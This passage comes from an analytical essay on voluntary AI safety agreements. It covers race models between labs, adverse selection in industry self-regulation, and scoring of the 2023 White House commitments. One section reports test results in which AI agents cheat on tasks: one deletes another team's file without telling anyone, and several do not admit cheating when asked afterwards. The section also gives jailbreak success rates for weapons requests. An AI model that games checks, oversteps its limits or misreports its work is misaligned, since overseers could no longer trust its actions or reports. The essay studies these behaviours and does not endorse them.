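where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. The number α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both also discount future profits.

The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh, who define this term, compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by departing from it.

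| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 1 | only pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing makes both faster by 1 − *g*, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of their profits. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is better even for the two firms jointly. The upper cutoff concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up but gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, so it slows only if the hazard is larger than that.

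The middle range is the most relevant to a voluntary agreement. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together from a tie is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing together is worth 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But a leader that paces while its rival races gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing too. Each firm therefore paces if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. A public agreement might work without penalties in this case, because it only has to change what each firm expects of the other, whereas in the six-developer example staying out paid better whatever the others did.

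Cheating could undermine this expectation, however. One strategy that sustains pacing is to hold back as long as the rival does and race forever once it races, but this works only if a firm can see that its rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay *L* between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A cheating firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival then races too. If the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable only up to some maximum delay. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.6 units of time. These units don't correspond to months or years, so the figure can't be used to estimate how long real companies could hide their progress before pacing breaks down. They conclude that firms can benefit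 from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

Behavior rules compare well with speed limits on ease of detection, because a rival can test a public model's refusals and might notice a breach within days. They compare less well on the hazard, because a chatbot that flatters its users is unlikely to end the whole industry's profits. A rule against flattery would therefore probably fall in the range where only racing is stable. A rule against helping people grow dangerous pathogens fits the model much better.

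### Three labs and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race among three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

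A lab's payoff is the product of three factors: the probability that no catastrophe happens, a discount for waiting, and the lab's own value plus its expected share of a commercial prize. The prize is worth three times as much as a lab is without it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together.

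In Gan's baseline, three racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets one research share for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, lowers that share to 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. The labs then finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best rule results in a finish at 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

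Only the figures for the common rule are results of Gan's model. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share for racing labs, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the labs chose that share. The model is better at showing why labs go so fast. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, where H is the total hazard over the period. Under a common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers H by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts it only if the same delay by every lab would lower H by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds.

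One lab's restraint achieves far less than the same restraint by all three, as these figures from Gan show.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share in response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little, but most of the gain comes from removing the restrained lab's own danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent while that lab nearly stopped, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times a lab's other value, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value.

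Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint can be stable, but their firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Gan's labs each choose one constant research share and can't punish a rival that breaks its word. Part of his pessimism about pledges therefore comes from assuming that labs can't respond to each other in this way, which he lists among the model's limits.

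### A safety minimum for every lab

The closest thing to a behavior baseline in Gan's model is a minimum level of safety effort. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule on research, the chance is 4.1 percent with the same 25 percent safety share. Most of this difference comes from speed, since under the common rule the chance is 5.8 percent even when labs spend only 5 percent on safety.

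The labs offset part of the benefit by racing harder, raising the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 75 percent. Companies that adopt the same refusals might likewise compete harder on whatever the rules leave open, such as how long their chatbots keep people talking. But with the other 25 percent going to safety, the labs in the model have no computing power left for customers. They can choose this only because the model leaves customer payments out of a lab's payoff, so a real lab would probably speed up less. The omission matters even more for behavior rules, because their main cost to a developer may be the lost revenue from customers it turns away.

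Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House accord. Its audits could lower risk by improving safety work, but they don't change each lab's incentive to speed up, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

### Publishing findings is different from releasing weights

Gan's labs also slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All three then work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so no lab can win the prize by being faster. Each lab's research moves the shared finishing date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so a lab deciding whether to do more research faces the same tradeoff as the industry. It no longer gets the full benefit of arriving sooner in exchange for a third of the danger.

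Gan calls this "open source", a term people also use for releasing a model's weights. Sharing a finding, such as a better training method, helps rivals build their next model, but they can't learn from a model's weights how the developer made it. A company could release the weights of last year's model, keep its best methods secret, and stay just as far ahead. The result therefore gives no reason to expect open weights to slow the race, and it has no bearing on whether people will strip the refusals from a released model.

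Even publishing findings would probably work less well in practice than in the model. Gan points out that labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the head start. Gan also notes that foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish, which the model leaves out.

### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to modeling a voluntary baseline, because its developers can sign a commitment, refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Two teams race for a large prize that takes an average of 100 development steps to reach. Working safely costs money and is slower. In the main example, an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned.

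Whether there is a problem to solve depends on that probability. Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, so going fast is better for both if the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, safe work wins out without any agreement. Between these figures, both teams would do better if both were safe, but unsafe work spreads. Han and colleagues model this spread by simulating a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies have done best.

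Some teams sign and comply, and some of those also punish cheaters. Others sign and cheat, refuse to sign and openly work unsafely, or refuse to sign but work safely anyway. A team faces a penalty only if it breaks a promise, and the penalty slows its development. In one version, the other team imposes the penalty and slows its own development by doing so. In another, an outside institution imposes it.

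With these penalties, honest holdouts dominate at low risk, where the teams jointly gain from going fast. In the lower part of the problem range, members who comply and punish cheaters take over. At higher risk, most teams work safely without signing. Penalties imposed by an institution give similar results. When Han and colleagues instead punish all unsafe work, whether or not the team had signed, strong penalties also suppress risk-taking at low risk, an outcome they call over-regulation. Some cheating signers survive when punishers lose a lot relative to the damage they inflict. A pledge without penalties, like the White House accord, would deter cheaters even less.

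Honest holdouts are never punished, but they don't do well in the problem range because members work safely only with partners who have also signed. A holdout therefore faces rivals as reckless as itself and doesn't benefit from others' restraint. Such conditional commitments work only if the threat behind them is believable. The result may not depend entirely on that threat, since a variant in which compliant players stay safe even without an agreement produced similar levels of safety.

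Two features of the model make it hard to apply this result directly to behavior rules. First, each promise is between one pair of teams, so a team can be safe toward one rival and reckless toward another. A company with a public chatbot can't limit its refusals to its competition with the companies that signed. Second, the reckless team loses its winnings in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. When Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as collectively better at low risk, they mean better for the two teams. Counting harm to the public would shrink the range in which leaving holdouts alone is harmless.

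### Whether a low minimum can make AI less safe

Companies often build products on another developer's model, so two parties may work on the safety of the same product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when the law sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. This minimum carries strict penalties, so it is firmer than a voluntary baseline.

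In their simplest model, the developer of a general-purpose technology first brings it to some level of safety, and a specialist that adapts it for customers can then raise that level. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two split in proportions agreed in advance. Each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each nets 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.49 but sets no requirement for the developer. The developer can stop investing in safety and net 0.245, because the specialist will meet the minimum alone. The specialist's share of revenue is also 0.245 and its cost is 0.2401,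 so it still earns slightly more than it would by giving up. The minimum therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

The drop is small here, but a minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire under any revenue split that gives each side a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

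Legal minimums for both parties can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1.0, safety doubles and each party nets 0.25. Without a law, neither could trust the other to do its part, even though both would have liked that outcome.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that minimum safety requirements do not backfire. The paper considers one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, where both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The business bears the cost of an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. A minimum requirement for the businesses either changes nothing or raises the total level of safety. A minimum requirement for the provider never lowers the total, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

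The two models differ in how businesses respond when the provider does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs more than the last, so an unregulated business adds the same fixed amount of safety whatever it receives, and the product gets worse if the provider does less. A legal minimum forces the business to make up part of the shortfall, which makes doing less attractive to the provider. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety training costs the same, and businesses top up whatever they receive until they reach the level that suits them. They already do this without regulation, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to leave safety work to them.

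The timing of the bargain also matters, especially where the provider does all the safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of revenue when it decides how much to invest. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so customers pay it less if it leaves more of the work to them. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the cost function and to the earlier work's lack of a direct model of bargaining and competition. Real contracts could resemble either model, and a long fixed-price contract would be closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

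Tsoy also finds that competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, while the provider may invest less. A business that reduces its accident costs can take sales from its rivals, which is a gain for that business but not for the industry. With three businesses and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth about 1.67 times as much to the business as to the industry. The provider's safety work helps every customer, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The businesses would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but they negotiate one at a time.

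"Too much" safety here means too much for industry profit. It doesn't mean that the public would be better off with less, since Tsoy's main comparison leaves out direct harm to consumers and he also excludes catastrophic risks. His results apply best to behavior that business customers want anyway, such as not giving bad legal advice, and have little bearing on refusals that paying customers would rather remove.

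A baseline signed by model developers would set a minimum for the provider. Tsoy expects providers to invest too little in safety, and neither model predicts that a minimum for them would backfire. The case that worries Laufer and colleagues would arise if developers left safety to weak rules for the companies that build on their models. In an extension of Tsoy's model, having an open-weight alternative lowers the fees a provider can charge but doesn't change how much it invests in safety. A business that actually uses the open-weight model generally gets less safety, because it loses the provider's extra training.

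### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown for behavior rules is how much a breach by one developer endangers the others. Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion changes from "only racing" to "only pacing" as this shared danger grows, but they don't estimate the danger from data. Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgment from one scenario. When he uses 25 percent, the common rule cuts the chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 11.8 percent, no reward for speed makes the labs in his model choose the research share he assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume development at full speed.

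The value of being first is just as uncertain. Gan assumes a research share, which determines only the combined effect of the size of the prize and how strongly it favors the earliest lab, so he has to assume one of these to calculate the other. For behavior rules, the corresponding figure is the number of customers a developer wins by answering requests that its rivals refuse. None of the five models includes this figure, although market data could help estimate it.

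The effect of penalties in Han and colleagues' model depends on how much they slow the cheater and how much they harm the punisher. Neither quantity has an obvious counterpart in a pledge enforced only by embarrassment. The dispute between Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy may be easier to settle, because it depends partly on contracts that companies have already signed. Researchers would need to know whether a provider's fees fall when it leaves more safety work to its customers, but the companies have little reason to publish their contracts.

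## Signing without complying

A developer can also free-ride by signing the baseline, taking the credit that members get, and skipping the burdensome part. This can be worse for compliant members than a rival that stays out, because a holdout doesn't share their label.

In the six-developer example, a members-only benefit worth 3 left a developer 0.5 better off for adopting the rules. But a developer that signs and ignores the rules gets the 3 without giving up the 3.5 that compliance requires. That leaves it 3 better off than if it had held out and 2.5 better off than if it had complied. A bigger reward for members therefore also attracts more developers that sign without complying.

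Threatening to expel cheaters does little to deter them unless auditors catch most of them. Suppose an auditor catches a cheater with probability *p*, and the cheater then loses the benefit. Cheating is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and complying is worth 0.5, so complying is better only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If a cheater who is caught also loses customers worth 3, *p* only has to be above about 42 percent.

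### How pretenders can drive out sincere members

So far the label has been worth 3 no matter who holds it, but in practice a label loses value when people suspect that some of its holders ignore the rules. Suppose outsiders can't tell which members comply but know roughly how many do, and the label is worth 3 times the share that comply. If two of the six members only pretend to comply, it is worth 2. A sincere member, one that would leave rather than cheat, now loses 0.5 by staying. When it leaves, only three of the remaining five comply, the label drops to 1.8, and the next sincere member has even more reason to leave. This continues until only the two pretenders remain and the label is worth nothing.

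Economists call this adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse it, and the average quality of the cars still for sale falls. In a voluntary program, adverse selection can start before any member leaves, because the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from a respectable label. For example, after an accident, a member can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

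Adverse selection concerns which companies join. In a related problem called moral hazard, a company that joined in good faith stops trying because the label shields it from criticism. Both problems depend on outsiders not knowing how members behave, so pretending to comply should be harder under rules on behavior, which outsiders can test, than under rules on process.

### The chemical industry's program without penalties

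The evidence on whether this happens comes mostly from other industries. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which the industry's main trade association made a condition of membership in 1989. Companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much.

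Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a persistent offender, but it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their emissions, to compare members with other chemical companies. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies to 160 over the program's first six years. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and counted a facility as dirty only if it emitted more than they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

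By this measure, dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members also tended to be larger and better known, and to work in branches of the industry that pollute more. The program's appeal may not explain all of this, since a company that already belonged to the association in 1989 had to adopt Responsible Care or quit. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew that membership required the program, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out.

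The program doesn't seem to have made its members improve faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly when King and Lenox measured emissions relative to similar plants. That difference wasn't statistically significant after they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are more confident that the program didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

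Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have turned the attention of activists and regulators toward companies outside the program, in which case it did some good, but mostly among the holdouts.

However, King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were quitting to avoid association with dirty ones. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) argues that big companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed because so much of the industry's reputation was their own. A company that left would also have lost its place in the trade association's lobbying. An AI baseline attached to something else that developers want might keep its members for similar reasons, even if several of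 them ignored it.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In a student newspaper's coverage of the research, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security program with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the program.

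### Expulsion and outside audits

In a 2003 study, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programs to see whether their rules affected who joined. As Lenox summarizes it, the sample had more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting companies tended to join in at least one program, while the cleaner ones did in another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful ones did not.

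Four programs are too few to establish that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox presents it only as a likely explanation. The explanation is plausible, because a company that plans to ignore the rules has less reason to join if it expects to be publicly expelled a year later. Expulsion is also close to the most that a trade association can do, since antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another and any member can escape a fine by quitting. But an expelled company becomes a holdout, so the threat is weak if holdouts do well.

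In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash got a more encouraging result for the environmental management standard ISO 14001. They measured how long each of about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act spent in violation of government rules. They estimate that certified plants spent less time in violation than they would have without certification, after accounting for each plant's earlier record and the possibility that well-run plants are more likely to seek a certificate.

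Another study by the same researchers, *Covenants with weak swords*, covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

Like early Responsible Care, ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions and admits companies with bad records. But under ISO 14001, an outside auditor normally certifies each plant and returns every year. (A company may declare its own compliance, though the standard strongly encourages an outside audit.) Setting up and auditing the management system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and a US Environmental Protection Agency official put the figure for large plants at about $1 million.

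Potoski and Prakash think the audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system catches those that happen because nobody at the plant knew the rule. They have no direct evidence for this. The price of the audits may matter as well. A company that intends to change nothing can sign a pledge for free, but to join an audited program it would have to pay an auditor and risk a bad report. Such requirements keep out some pretenders before anyone has to expel them.

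The studies don't establish that audited programs work and unaudited ones don't, because they measured different things, and a plant can emit a great deal without breaking the law. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists three less optimistic studies of these systems from 2003 to 2005, one of them by King, Lenox and a colleague. Potoski and Prakash also count ISO 14001 as a program with weak monitoring and sanctions, so their results can't show that harsh penalties are necessary.

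Still, of the programs described here, the worst record came where members graded themselves and none had ever been expelled, and an outside check is the most plausible reason ISO 14001 did better. The White House accord, which has external auditors but no penalties, falls in between. How much its auditors can achieve will depend partly on what they have to check, since even an ISO 14001 auditor can approve the paperwork of a plant that pollutes heavily.

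### What became of the 2023 commitments

AI companies have their own record of keeping voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven of them made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research harm to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. These are mainly rules on process, so how well companies have kept them is little evidence of whether they would keep to shared refusals.

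Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and no point if the researchers found no such evidence. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence runs to the end of 2024, so the results don't describe what the companies do today.

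The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had had the least time.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure in its abstract.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and 11 companies met none. Some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own and may have had few weights to protect, which is a reason to blame the commitment as well as the companies. But the 11 also included Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which do develop their own models.

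Companies did better on promises that already suited them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models for testing. The average on labeling AI-generated content was 92 percent, but many companies got full marks by default because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

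Some promises were worded so narrowly that they were hard to break. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a signatory could argue that most of its products weren't covered. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company on its flagship model, but a company trying to do the minimum could have read the text more narrowly.

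### Whether joining changes a company

The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may well help a company keep its promises, since the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to make compliance easier, but the difference in scores doesn't prove that it does.

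But the same gap would appear if companies that were already careful had founded the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, the month they made their commitments. They were also among the companies with the most advanced models and the most money for safety staff. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later and had the lowest scores of the six, at 67 percent each. This is equally consistent with the Forum improving its members over time and with the keenest companies joining first.

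The scoring explains a little of the gap. One indicator was whether a company takes part in a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that met it did so by belonging to this forum. That indicator can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of a gap of almost 34.

Early signatories also did better. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. All of them had at least 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain much of the gap. They think the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. However, Inflection, one of the first seven signatories, scored only 37 percent.

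Research on certification faces the same difficulty. Blackman, in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, points out that a program will have little effect if it mainly attracts plants that already meet its standard. Its members' good records would then make it look more effective than it is, the opposite of the problem with Responsible Care, whose members started out behind. Potoski and Prakash could partly correct for this because they had each plant's record from before certification. Nobody scored the AI companies on these 30 indicators before July 2023, so the 2024 scores don't show how much any of them changed.

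### What public documents leave out

A score built on public documents measures disclosure, which can overstate or understate what a company actually does. A company that protects its weights extremely well gets a zero if it keeps the details secret, and it may have good reason to, since a full description would help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company met each security indicator without apparently giving away anything useful, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

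A company can earn a point for a published policy that it doesn't follow. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

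A 53 percent average means that on nearly half of the points, a member of the public couldn't confirm from the companies' own documents that they had kept their word. It doesn't mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. For adverse selection this may be almost as bad, because promises that nobody can check are the easiest for pretenders to make. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months on what they have done for each commitment, and that the commitments state what would count as proof.

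### How differently members' models behave

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what companies choose to publish. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public set of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. One of them measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work (also known as reward hacking). The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

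The table has results for models from four members of the White House accord. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
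| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The accord sets no limit on cheating, so a company whose agent cheats in most runs hasn't broken its word. The table suggests that a customer can learn little from a signature on a broad agreement. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, nearly as wide a spread as the whole table. A company that signs once may sell a dozen models of different ages, sizes and prices, so a baseline that promised honest agents would have to specify whether the promise covers all of them, including the cheap ones, or only the flagship.

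Gray Swan also tries to trick models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a test closer to the refusals that a behavior baseline would contain. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. The gap between the two models is much narrower than for cheating, perhaps because every large developer already wants its models to refuse these requests.

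King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary program may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Such outsiders seem easier to find for rules on AI behavior than they were for chemical plants. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them without improving it generally. If a baseline included a limit on cheating, a tracker like Gray Swan's could show within weeks of a release which members exceeded it.

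The limit would have to specify the test, however, because developers' rankings can change from one test to another. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published cheating rates for five older models on cybersecurity tasks, counting any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 percent. That reverses the two developers' order in Gray Swan's test, where OpenAI does better. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that the models often didn't admit to cheating when the testers asked them afterwards. An auditor would therefore need the full record of what an agent did, which its developer usually holds.

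## How much harm partial coverage prevents

Even if every member complies, a baseline changes only the members' models. How much harm that prevents depends largely on whether the people affected would look for another model. Someone who gets sound medical advice from a chatbot has no reason to look for a worse one, but a hacker who is refused will likely try another.

### Harms that add up and harms set by the weakest developer

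Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. In Hirshleifer's example, each resident of a low-lying island builds the seawall along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbors build. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

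For most everyday harms from AI, the total is the sum of separate harms to individual users. Suppose ten million people a day ask chatbots about drug doses, and all the chatbots make the same mistakes. If the developers serving eight million of them fix the problem, about 80 percent of the mistakes disappear, and the other two million people are no worse off. A rule like this doesn't make chatbots refuse anything, so it gives nobody a reason to switch to one that doesn't follow it.

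Deliberate misuse is closer to the case of the seawall, where the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that is willing and good enough, so protection depends largely on the least restricted capable model. Restrictions on other models still prevent some harm, because some people give up after a refusal and the willing model may be worse at the job. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analyzes "weaker-link" goods, for which the weakest contribution matters most but the others also count. Hirshleifer's rule, under which only the weakest contribution counts, is the extreme case.

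Accidents caused by the models themselves also fall in between. If each of six developers has the same independent 5 percent risk as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 percent. If four of them adopt rules that cut their own risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to about 13 percent, and if all six do, to about 6 percent. Partial adoption therefore roughly halves the risk, and most of what remains comes from the two holdouts.

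### A formula for the share prevented

For harms that begin with a user's request, a simple formula gives a rough answer:

share of harm prevented = *m* × *q* × (1 − *d*)

- *m* is the members' share of the relevant requests.
- *q* is the share of harmful requests that the members' rules stop.
- *d* is displacement, the share of those stopped requests that people take to another model, which answers them.

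Suppose, using invented numbers, that members receive 80 percent of harmful requests and stop 90 percent of those, or 72 percent of the total. If the requests come from casual users, and only 10 percent of those stopped try another model, the baseline prevents about 65 percent of the harm (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they come from determined users, and 95 percent try another model, it prevents just under 4 percent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05).

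Recruiting more members prevents little additional harm among determined users. Raising *m* from 80 to 95 percent increases the harm prevented among casual users from 65 to 77 percent, but among determined users only from 3.6 to 4.3 percent. With *m* at 80 percent, reducing determined users' displacement from 95 to 50 percent would prevent 36 percent of the harm among them. But displacement won't fall that far while even one capable model that complies with their requests is easy to find, so the last such model matters far more than its market share suggests.

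Determined users probably lower *q* as well, because they rephrase and try again. If a model refuses 90 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator can close the account of someone who keeps asking, but a refusal rate measured on single requests still overstates the protection against a patient attacker.

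### Evidence on displacement

Nobody appears to have measured *d* for AI models. The nearest evidence comes from websites that banned users and from police action against online drug markets.

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that an unusually large number of the forums' users then left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. The study couldn't follow the people who left. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but in one of them the users who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before. Not everyone moved to the new sites, but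 those who did may have been the users of most concern.

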